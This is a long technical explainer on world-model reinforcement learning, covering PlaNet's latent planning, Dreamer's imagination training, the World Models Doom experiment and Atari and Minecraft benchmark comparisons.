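Training should make the recorded images as probable as possible under the model, given the recorded actions. The exact probability is an average over every sequence of latent states that the model might have gone through:

$$p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = E_{p}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute this average for a neural network, and estimating it from random draws works badly because most draws don't fit the recording. Even in the corridor, a sequence of six guessed lamp states matches the real one only once in 64 tries. The solution is to draw the latent states from the encoder, which has seen the images, and to correct for the change by multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities:

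$$p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = E_{q}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)\; p(s_t \mid h_t)}{q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)}\Big]$$

The last step is to take logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. (For 0.1 and 0.9, the two are −0.69 and −1.20.) Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \underbrace{E_q\big[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{E_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\big)\big]}_{\text{KL term}} \Big)$$

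Training raises the right-hand side, and PlaNet adds a matching prediction term for the rewards.

The reconstruction term is higher when the model can reconstruct the image more accurately from the latent state. PlaNet models each pixel value as a Gaussian with fixed variance, so this term equals minus half the squared error between the predicted and real images, plus a constant.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln *q* − ln *p* over draws from *q*. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. In PlaNet it measures how much the image changed the model's estimate of the latent state. Reducing it trains the forward model to predict the latent state that the encoder will infer, and it also discourages the encoder from storing details that the forward model could not have predicted. Planning depends on this term because a rollout uses only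 the forward model's predictions. Training on reconstruction alone would produce a model that compresses images well but cannot predict future states.

### What the lamp costs

The two terms conflict over the lamp. Before the image arrives, the model's bell curve for the lamp number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Afterwards, the encoder could move the mean to 0.9 for a lit lamp or −0.9 for a dark one and narrow the standard deviation to 0.44. The KL term would then be about 0.83 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and training can't reduce it by improving predictions because the lamp is random.

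If the latent state didn't record whether the lamp was on, the image predictor would predict a half-lit lamp. Say the lamp changes some of the image's numbers from 0 to 1. Each prediction would be wrong by 0.5, which adds 0.125 to the reconstruction term. A lamp of three pixels, or nine numbers, would add over 1.1, more than the 0.83 added by storing its state. The model will therefore learn to store it, although the planner has no use for it. PlaNet's actual settings make this even more likely, because the KL term has no effect on training whenever it is below 3 nats. In the corridor, storing the state of even a one-pixel lamp would therefore add nothing to the loss.

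One lamp takes up little of a vector of 230 numbers, but a busy, unpredictable background could take up a lot. Conversely, a one-pixel bullet barely affects the reconstruction term even if it ends the game, so the model may have to learn about it from rewards. Models that don't predict images avoid both problems but have other difficulties.

### Latent overshooting

The KL term trains the model to predict one step ahead from a latent state that the encoder has just corrected with a real image, but a rollout gets no such corrections. A perfect one-step model would also be perfect over 12 steps, but a model of limited size has to make some errors, and the model with the smallest one-step errors isn't always the most accurate over many steps.

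Hafner and colleagues proposed a remedy called latent overshooting. It starts from the encoder's state *d* steps back, runs the forward model without images up to step *t*, and compares the prediction with the encoder's state at *t*. It does this for every distance up to a maximum *D*, replacing the single KL term with an average:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \beta_d\, E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid o_{\le t})\,\|\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

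Here *s*ₜ₋₁ comes from the rollout that began at step *t* − *d*, and the weights β set how much each distance counts. The method compares only latent states, so it doesn't have to generate extra images. For distances above one, training adjusts the forward model's prediction and holds the encoder's state fixed. Otherwise the encoder could satisfy the objective by producing states that are easy to predict but less informative.

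Latent overshooting substantially improved several other models that Hafner and colleagues tried, but it made the RSSM slightly worse, so the final agent doesn't use it. The February 2019 blog post describes an earlier version, so it still presents latent overshooting as one of the two main components.

### One decision

One of PlaNet's tasks is cartpole swing-up, in which a cart on a rail has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The action is a push of varying strength to the left or right. To choose one push, the agent goes through these steps:

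1. It encodes the latest image and updates its latent state.
2. It sets up 12 bell curves, one for each push in the plan, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. It draws 1,000 plans from these curves. For each plan it simulates one sequence of latent states and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. It keeps the 100 plans with the highest totals and refits the means and widths of the 12 curves to them.
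5. It repeats the drawing and refitting until it has done ten rounds.
6. It carries out the mean of the first curve and discards the rest of the plan.

The search for the next action starts again from mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rolling horizon evolution with a shift buffer would keep the remaining moves of the previous plan, but Hafner and colleagues discarded them so that the search would not get stuck near an old plan. They also found that simulating each plan once was enough, despite the random draws, and used the saved computation to try more plans.

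PlaNet holds each chosen action for several simulator steps, a technique called action repeat. In cartpole it holds each push for eight steps, so a plan of 12 actions covers 96 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Hafner and colleagues tested different planning horizons by running the planner with the true simulator on a running task. A horizon of 6 was too short to work well, around 8 was best, and much longer horizons did worse because there were too many possible plans to search. Even with this perfect model, scores ranged from 132 to 837 depending on the planner's settings.

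The agent gathers its own training data. It starts with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between training the model for 100 updates and playing one episode, which it adds to its data. It chooses its actions in these episodes by planning, with some random noise added. Each update uses 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps.

### Six control tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated physics tasks from *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). Besides cartpole, the tasks were touching a target with a two-part arm (reacher), running with a two-legged robot (cheetah), spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in the cup it is attached to, and standing up and walking (walker). Each has a maximum score of 1,000. They compared PlaNet with two model-free algorithms. A3C received exact joint positions and other internal measurements, while D4PG learned from images, as PlaNet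 did. They also ran PlaNet's planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model.

| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | A3C, 100,000 episodes | Planner with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 862 | 558 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 967 | 285 | 964 |
| Cheetah | 662 | 524 | 214 | 656 |
| Finger | 700 | 985 | 129 | 825 |
| Cup | 930 | 980 | 105 | 993 |
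| Walker | 951 | 968 | 311 | 994 |

After 1,000 training episodes, a hundredth as many as D4PG used, PlaNet came close to D4PG's performance on cartpole, cup and walker and beat it on cheetah. Hafner and colleagues report that PlaNet needed 200 times less data on average, which would require it to have reached its final performance well before the last episode. Training took 10 to 20 hours on one GPU.

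PlaNet scored clearly lower than D4PG on reacher and finger, apparently for different reasons. On reacher, the planner scored 964 with the true simulator, so the learned model probably caused most of the gap. On finger, the planner scored only 825 even with the true simulator, 160 points below D4PG. A better model could have closed less than half of that task's gap.

PlaNet's wins over A3C mean less than they seem to. *DeepMind Control Suite* also reports results after 24 hours of training, where A3C scored 881 on cartpole swing-up, 643 on cup and 447 on finger. The cartpole score is higher than PlaNet's.

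A later comparison was much less favourable to PlaNet. Hafner and colleagues had picked the action repeat separately for each domain. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, the paper that introduced Dreamer, ran PlaNet again for 5,000 episodes with the repeat fixed at 2:

| Task | Original action repeat | Original score | Score with repeat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 8 | 821 | 313 |
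| Reacher | 4 | 832 | 469 |
| Cheetah | 4 | 662 | 496 |
| Cup | 4 | 930 | 456 |
| Finger | 2 | 700 | 495 |
| Walker | 2 | 951 | 945 |

With a repeat of 2, twelve actions cover only 24 simulator steps, which may be too few to plan the pole's swing-up in cartpole. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell on the finger task, which had used a repeat of 2 from the beginning. Across all 20 tasks in *Dream to Control*, PlaNet averaged 333. It scored below 7 on five tasks, including swinging up a pendulum and two tasks with a hopping robot.

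### Which parts mattered

Hafner and colleagues removed parts of PlaNet one at a time. Without the stochastic state, the agent did not learn at all. They suggest the stochastic state matters because the camera doesn't show everything about how an episode starts, which makes the task look random to the agent, and because the noise may give plans a safety margin. A planner that searches thousands of plans tends to find those that look good only because the model is wrong, which is known as model exploitation. Such a plan is less likely to be chosen if the model's predictions vary from one sample to the next.

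Later work suggests that the stochastic state is not always essential. *LeWorldModel* has a deterministic predictor and plans successfully with the cross-entropy method. Unlike PlaNet, it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never reconstructs images, and either difference might explain why it doesn't need a stochastic state.

Scores were lower on all six tasks without the memory. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to the need to carry information over many steps. In the cartpole task, for example, the camera is fixed, so the cart can leave the picture and the agent has to remember where it went.

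When the agent trained on episodes of random actions instead of planned ones, it also did worse on every task and could not succeed on cartpole, finger or walker. A walker that acts at random spends its time on the floor, so the data contains no examples of walking. A forward model trained on that data may predict it accurately and still be useless for the task.

Performance also fell on all tasks when the agent chose the best of 1,000 random plans instead of searching iteratively. But this version tried only a tenth as many plans, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of refitting from the benefit of trying more plans.

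All of these versions kept the latent space. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) tested whether it was needed. They compared five kinds of model on seven control tasks, using the same planner and training data for each. On cheetah, a model that predicted each image from earlier images scored 503, and a latent model in PlaNet's style scored 502. The image model scored higher on cartpole swing-up (685 to 413), and the latent model scored higher on finger (373 to 148). Latent planning takes less computation, but these results do not show that it leads to better decisions.

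Predicting images during training made a bigger difference. A model that predicted only rewards scored 217 on cheetah and 258 on cartpole swing-up, though it did about as well as the others on reacher and cup. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues made the latent model predict only part of each image, scores fell as the part got smaller. So using capacity for reconstruction helped in these tasks, probably because nearly everything in the image was relevant to the task. It might hurt in a game whose screen is full of blinking lamps that don't affect play.

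### One agent for six tasks

Hafner and colleagues also trained a single PlaNet agent on all six tasks. It collected an episode of each task in turn and had to recognise the task from the images. Some robots have more joints than others, so the researchers gave every task the same number of action values, and tasks that needed fewer ignored the rest. The agent learned to solve all six, although more slowly than six separate agents. The blog post reported a better result for the earlier version, in which the single agent matched the average score of separate agents. It learned more slowly on cartpole, but on walker it learned faster and reached a higher final score.

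One set of weights can evidently hold several forward models. But the agent trained on every task it was tested on, so the experiment doesn't show that learning five tasks helps with a sixth.

### Beyond continuous control

None of these tasks is a game like those in the General Video Game AI competitions, and PlaNet's scores do not show that it could play one. Its planner samples each action from a normal distribution, which does not suit discrete choices such as "left" or "right". The discrete version of the cross-entropy method could handle such choices, but Hafner and colleagues did not try it. They first tested discrete actions with Dreamer, on a few Atari games and one level of a 3D maze environment. *Dream to Control* acknowledged that agents trained purely in a world model were not yet competitive on such games.

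The tasks have no opponents either. PlaNet's model could treat an opponent as one more source of randomness and learn how it usually moves. The planner would then choose actions that work well against typical replies, and an opponent that searched for the best reply could beat it.

Long puzzles would be harder still. A Sokoban level can take dozens of moves, and the reward for placing a box may lie far beyond a 12-step horizon. All 1,000 plans would then have the same predicted reward, so the planner would be choosing the best 100 at random. Replanning couldn't free a box that the agent had already pushed into a corner. Mistakes are easier to undo in the control tasks, where the agent can usually swing a fallen pole back up.

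PlaNet was not tested on new rules. It learns each task from scratch over as many as 1,000 episodes, or a million simulator steps. That is much less training data than D4PG uses, but an agent in an unfamiliar game may get only a few attempts.

### What replaced PlaNet

Dreamer surpassed PlaNet as an agent within a year. It kept PlaNet's RSSM but used it to train a policy, and averaged 823 across 20 tasks, while PlaNet averaged 333. It also needed about 3 hours of computing per million simulator steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

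The RSSM has stayed in use much longer. *DWMP* (2026), a system that guides a humanoid robot past obstacles, still combines a GRU memory with a Gaussian stochastic state. *ARROW* (2026) keeps the GRU but replaces the Gaussian state with 32 discrete variables of 32 classes each, as recent versions of Dreamer do. A discrete variable suits the corridor's lamp better because it can represent "lit" and "dark" directly.

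*TD-MPC2* (2023) keeps the planning but drops image reconstruction and adds a value function, an estimate of the rewards beyond the planning horizon. Hafner and colleagues had suggested that this addition would improve PlaNet. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested how much the value function contributes by planning with TD-MPC2's forward model alone. On pendulum and cartpole swing-up, scores were close to random with horizons of up to 10 steps, and the planner needed 20 to 50 steps to do better. At those longer horizons, a model trained on exact measurements reached about 900 points, matching the full agent. Models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on pendulum and 400 on cartpole because errors built up over the longer rollouts.

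*LeWorldModel* uses neither images nor rewards as training targets. Its planner takes an image of the goal and searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the goal's. The same model can therefore be used for many goals in one environment, but someone has to supply the goal image, and in an unfamiliar game the agent may have no information about what a winning state looks like.

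The search still causes many of the failures in planners of this type. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied three recent latent models on pushing and navigation tasks. Two of the models take actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner draws all five independently. Their random differences largely cancel out, so the average action in a block has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per model step and repeated it for the whole block, as PlaNet had done with its action repeat. With the same models and number of rollouts, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so the search had caused at least 55% of the original failures.

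## Training a policy inside the model: Dreamer and screen-predicting models

PlaNet searches its model before every move and then discards almost all of the results. An agent trained in imagination instead learns a policy inside the model beforehand and then plays without searching.

PlaNet makes 120,000 predictions for each decision, whereas an agent trained in imagination encodes the latest screen, updates its memory and runs one small network that picks the action. The agent first needs a long period of simulated practice, which is worthwhile if it goes on to make many moves.

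A planner and a trained policy also respond differently when the model changes. Suppose a model of the corridor wrongly predicts that moving left from the start wins the game. Both will move left, and nothing will happen. Once the agent corrects the model, the planner finds the winning moves at its next decision. The policy keeps moving left until it has practised enough in the corrected model, because its weights still encode the old mistake. For the same reason, a new error in the model misleads a planner at once but a policy only gradually.

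### Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, published in 1991, combines real and simulated practice. A Dyna agent plays the real game, updates its model with what it observes, improves its policy or value estimates with transitions from the model, and repeats.

Suppose the agent in the corridor keeps a table of action values, all 0 at first. After each move, it sets the value of that move to the reward plus 0.9 times the best value in the next state. In its first game, it happens to move right twice and wins. The second move gets a value of 1, but the first still has 0, because the agent updated it when the values in the next state were all 0. Without a model, the agent would have to play the first move again to correct this. A Dyna agent has recorded that moving right from the start leads to the pushed arrangement, so it can repeat the update without playing and get 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

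A plain record of past moves would have worked just as well here. A model becomes more useful when it can predict the results of moves the agent hasn't tried, but those predictions are also the most likely to be wrong.

### A controller that exploited its model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a neural network's predictions of a video game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces their design to one Schmidhuber proposed in 1990. The game was a scenario in the shooter Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

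Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each screen into 64 numbers, and a second, recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. A linear controller with only 1,088 parameters chose each action from the current 64 numbers and the recurrent network's memory. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller's parameters to maximise survival time in the game simulated by the recurrent network.

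In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their design made this kind of model exploitation easier because the controller could read the model's internal memory, like a player with access to the game engine's hidden variables.

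Their remedy was to make the model more random. The recurrent network predicts a mixture of bell curves, so it can represent separate outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding fire. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the program draws from the mixture. The usual method raises each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing, a temperature of 0.5 cuts this to about 1%, and a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 13%. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

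| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got an almost perfect score in the model but did slightly worse in Doom than random play, which averaged 210. A controller trained at 1.15 easily solved the task in Doom. Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by testing in the real game.

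In "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber noted that random play supplied enough data only because the task was simple. For harder games, they recommended a cycle like Dyna's, in which the latest controller collects new data for the model.

### Dreamer's actor and critic

Dreamer follows that cycle. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues kept PlaNet's recurrent state-space model and replaced its planner with two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses an action based on the latent state. The critic estimates the value of a latent state under that policy.

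To train them, Dreamer takes latent states from recorded play and starts a rollout from each one, with the actor choosing the moves. The rollouts are short (16 steps in DreamerV3, the third version), so many of them end before any reward arrives. The critic supplies an estimate of what would have followed. Dreamer combines predicted rewards and the critic's estimates in a quantity called the λ-return:

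$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the predicted reward for the action at step *t*, *v* is the critic's estimate, and *c*ₜ is 0 if the model predicts that the game ends and 1 otherwise. At the end of the rollout, the return is the critic's estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout instead of on the critic.

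If a rollout moves right twice in the corridor and wins on the second move, that move's return is 1. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.95 and an untrained critic that gives every state a value of 0, the first move's return is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.855, close to the true value of 0.9. With λ = 0 it would be 0, because it would depend entirely on the untrained critic. With λ = 1 it would be exactly 0.9, but in longer games such returns vary a lot with the random events in each rollout. *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) describes λ as a compromise between these two kinds of error.

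The critic learns to predict the returns, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise them. In the first Dreamer, neural networks compute the predicted states from the actions and the predicted return from those states, so the program can use derivatives to calculate how a small change in each action would change the return. It holds the model fixed during this step, because training could otherwise raise the predicted return by making the model predict better outcomes.

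DreamerV3 trains its actor with a simpler method called Reinforce. Training makes an action more likely if its return is higher than the critic's estimate for that state, and less likely if the return is lower. In the real game, the agent just samples its moves from the actor.

The second version, DreamerV2 (2020), replaced the bell curves in the latent state with discrete variables, which suit either-or events better. But a random draw of a category has no slope, so training can't pass gradients through it in the ordinary way. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) names the solution, straight-through gradients. The model uses the category it drew to make predictions, but calculates gradients as if it had used the probabilities.

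### One configuration for every game

Reinforcement learning programs usually need their settings adjusted for each new kind of task. This is a serious obstacle in an unfamiliar game, because nobody knows beforehand how large or frequent the rewards will be. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) designed DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, to use the same settings for every task.

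One problem is the size of the numbers. Some games give a point at a time and others give thousands, and large errors can destabilise training. DreamerV3 compresses such quantities with a function called symlog:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This transformation turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.2, and it works for negative numbers too. For rewards and values, which may be random, the network instead spreads probability over a fixed set of numbers, spaced more widely as they get larger. If the target is 4 and the nearest numbers in the set are 2 and 6, training assigns each a probability of one half. The size of a training step then depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the reward.

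DreamerV3 encourages exploration by adding a small fixed bonus for keeping the actor's choices random. The bonus would be negligible in a game with returns in the thousands, so the program divides returns by their typical range (from the 5th to the 95th percentile). It never divides by less than 1, because in a game where the agent has found almost no reward, that would magnify tiny random differences in returns until they outweighed the bonus.

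The third device concerns PlaNet's KL term, which measures how much each image changes the model's estimate of the latent state. DreamerV3 uses this term twice. At full weight, it trains the predictions to match the encoder, and at a tenth of that weight, it trains the encoder to produce predictable states. Neither use has any effect below 1 nat. The model could therefore still store the corridor's lamp without penalty, because learning the result of a fair coin flip adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the term.

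Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each technique helped on average, the KL changes most, but each affected only some of the tasks. The combination seems to let one configuration work for so many games.

### Atari and Minecraft

DreamerV3 outscored specialised programs in many of the more than 150 tasks that Hafner and colleagues tried. On 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play for each, it beat MuZero while using much less computation. MuZero is an agent that searches in a model of rewards, values and policies.

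Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) measured an average of 3.74 for DreamerV3 after only 10 million frames of training per game. A new method that learns latent dynamics but does not train a policy inside them scored 2.54, and Rainbow, an older model-free agent, scored 1.08. DreamerV3 is still a standard baseline, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) reported that an agent called Wayfarer matched or beat it on a set of hard Atari games, by average score over the whole of training.

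The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in an endless, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain a series of items, such as a wooden and then an iron pickaxe, and DreamerV3 received only sparse rewards along the way. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. Each used one graphics processor for nine days, while an earlier agent, VPT, had needed human recordings and 720 processors for the same length of time.

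However, 100 million steps take about 58 days of continuous play at Minecraft's 20 steps per second. Hafner and colleagues also simplified the control for breaking blocks, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough. DreamerV3 can discover a long sequence of actions by itself, but it needs far more practice than a human would.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 practiced Minecraft entirely inside a model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play and no access to the game until the final test. It received the same screen image as a human player and used a mouse and keyboard.

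The model has two parts, with 2 billion parameters in total. One compresses video frames into vectors, and the other is a transformer that predicts the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. The transformer turns random noise into a prediction in four steps, while ordinary models of this type may take 64. During training, it learns to take large steps that match the result of several small ones.

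Hafner and colleagues first trained this model on the videos, then added outputs that imitate the human players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, they improved the policy using rollouts in the model, with a penalty that kept its behaviour close to the human players'. The penalty probably also limits model exploitation, since the model is most reliable for the kinds of action that appear in the recordings.

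In 1,000 one-hour test games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games. No earlier agent had found one after learning only from recordings. A vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. The agent was also faster after practicing in the model than after imitation alone, and the gain was larger for harder items.

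Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people who knew the game. Labels in the data marked 20 kinds of task, and a written sequence of tasks guided the agent towards diamonds during the test, so it did not have to discover what to do. An agent facing unfamiliar rules would have none of this help.

One experiment is more encouraging for such an agent. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the videos but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of them. The model got 85% of the benefit of knowing all the actions by one measure of image accuracy, and 100% by another. They then left out all the actions from two regions of the game that look very different from the rest, and the model still got 76% to 80% of the full benefit there. It did need video of those regions, because a model trained without any footage of one of them predicted it poorly.

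### From predicted screens to practice

Dreamer practises in latent states, but other models produce rollouts of predicted screens. Oh and colleagues (2015) trained a network to predict the next frame of an Atari game from recent frames and the player's action. In some games its predictions stayed realistic for about 100 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that model exploitation may be why such early work did not fully replace the real game with the model.

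SimPLe, by Kaiser and colleagues (2019), trained a policy inside a model that predicted Atari screens. It alternated between collecting real play, improving the model and training the policy in it. IRIS (2022) turned each screen into a short sequence of symbols and used a transformer to predict the next ones, much as a language model predicts words. DIAMOND (2024) generated each screen by diffusion. It started from noise and removed it step by step, using the preceding screens and actions as a guide, and its policy learned from the generated images.

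### The 100,000-step test

Kaiser and colleagues also introduced the usual test for agents of this type, Atari 100K. The agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to about two hours of play. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, used it to compare several agents that train in imagination, and *MINT* (2026) lists scores for two strong alternatives. One is EfficientZero, which searches in a learned model in MuZero's style. The other is BBF, a model-free agent with a large network. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores:

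| Agent | Use of a forward model | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Practice in latent states | 1.150 | 0.521 |
| DIAMOND | Practice in generated screens | 1.459 | 0.641 |
| Simulus | Practice in predicted symbols | 1.609 | 0.913 |
| EASimulus | Simulus with event prediction | 1.818 | 1.004 |
| EfficientZero | Search | 1.945 | 1.020 |
| BBF | None when choosing moves | 2.232 | 1.034 |

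BBF has the highest scores in this table, so a forward model isn't necessary for learning quickly from two hours of play. But BBF does learn to predict future latent states as an extra training task, which evidently can help an agent learn what matters on the screen even if it never uses the predictions to practise or plan.

The top three interquartile means are too close to rank. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) ran BBF with a quarter of its usual training updates per move and got 0.84. Combining five such networks raised this to 0.96 but took eight times the computing. Settings alone can therefore change a result by more than the gap between EASimulus and BBF. Reproductions also differ from original results. Peng and colleagues measured a mean of 1.15 for DreamerV3, while *NASDAQ* (2026) quotes 1.25 from the original work.

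An agent can have a mean normalised score well above 1 without beating the human reference in most games. EASimulus beat it in only 12 of the 26 games. In Breakout, EASimulus scored 236.5 against the human's 30.5, a normalised score of 8.2, which was about a sixth of its total across all the games. In Seaquest it scored 1,406 against the human's 42,055.

Training can also take a lot of computing time. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *JEDI* that learning from two hours of Atari play takes IRIS 168 hours and DIAMOND 98 hours on the same type of processor, while DreamerV3 takes 12 hours on an older one.

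### Strong agents with weak models

It is natural to assume that an agent which learned to play well inside a model must have a good model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this. They trained five agents in the usual way, froze each agent's final model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's own learning method. In Pong, the best possible result is 21 and the worst is −21:

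| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When Lu and colleagues had an independent player act in the frozen models of Pong, balls disappeared or changed direction for no reason, and in one model the paddle did not respond to the player's actions. They repeated the test on all 26 games with four of the agents, leaving out DIAMOND because of the computation required. The new policies did worse in at least 22 games for each agent. They trained each agent only once, but losses this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

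Lu and colleagues suggest that these models work well only near the current policy. During normal training, the policy changes a little, the agent plays the real game, and the new data corrects the model where the policy has just exploited it. A new policy starts out behaving differently, and the model is no longer corrected. There must be other causes too, because otherwise freezing a model partway through training would always hurt. It hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, but Simulus did not get worse.

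An agent's score is therefore weak evidence that its model can be reused with a planner or for a new goal in the same game. Either use requires testing the model separately.

### Interactive video generators as forward models

The same caution applies to the much larger video models that let a person walk around in a generated world. GameNGen (2024) generates Doom at 20 frames per second in response to a player's key presses. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) creates three-dimensional worlds at 24 frames per second, and its successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. These models predict the next screen from previous screens and an action, so they are forward models in form. A planner could easily copy the state by copying the recent frames that the model uses as input.

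The first obstacle to searching with these models is speed. A rate of 20 to 24 frames per second is comfortable for a human player but slow for a search. At Dreamer 4's 21 frames per second on one processor, the 120,000 predictions PlaNet makes for each move would take about 95 minutes. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Training in imagination suits these models better because the agent makes the slow predictions before it plays.

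Memory and consistency with the rules also vary widely. Hafner and colleagues asked a human player to carry out 16 tasks inside several Minecraft models, such as building a wall, rowing a boat or looking away from an object and back:

| Model | Frames per second | Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 1.0 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | about 5 | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
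| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |

After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. This looks plausible on video because people who place a few blocks often go on to build something, but it makes the model useless for finding out what an action does. Dreamer 4 got the building tasks right, though items in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. Its nine seconds of memory would cover the corridor's six moves, but not a key picked up several minutes ago. Genie 3's memory lasts about a minute, but Hafner and colleagues could not include it in the test because it offers only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

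The remaining obstacle is reward. GameNGen and Genie 3 generate images but not rewards, so planning with them requires an added component that scores each image. Dreamer 4 learned its reward predictor from labelled events in the recordings. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts robot policies inside a world model, trains a classifier for each task to recognise success from demonstrations. It also uses a second model, A2World, but only to rehearse old tasks, because A2World is not accurate enough to optimise a policy in.

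Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can improve by practicing inside an interactive video model, provided that the model was trained on thousands of hours of recordings of the same game and the designers supplied the rewards. Neither the recordings nor the rewards are available for a game with new rules.

### Should a model predict pixels?

The main argument for predicting screens is that every step gives the model something to learn from. In a game with rare rewards, an agent may play for a long time before it sees one, but each new image provides thousands of pixel values to predict. DreamerV3's performance fell much further when Hafner and colleagues stopped image reconstruction from shaping its latent states than when they stopped reward and value prediction from shaping them.

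Generated screens can also preserve details that a compressed state loses. In the scores that Peng and colleagues compiled, DIAMOND got 132.5 in Breakout, where the player has to follow a small ball, and DreamerV3 got 26.9. But DreamerV3 did better in other games, such as Bank Heist, where it scored 1,019 and DIAMOND scored 20.

One argument against predicting pixels is that a small object hardly affects the loss, even if it matters a lot in the game. To counter this in Pong, Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the area around the ball. For four of the five models, new policies trained on images from the frozen model then scored 5.8 to 12 points higher. The best of these policies, trained in DIAMOND's model, still lost by an average of one point. Adding such a penalty works only if someone already knows that the ball is important.

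Peng and colleagues found a more automatic way to direct the model's attention, which is to have it predict events as well as images. An event is a change that is unusual for a particular pixel, such as when a bullet crosses an empty sky. A constantly blinking lamp should soon stop counting as an event, because the method learns that both of its colours are normal for those pixels. On six Atari games, removing event prediction lowered the average normalised score by about 0.4.

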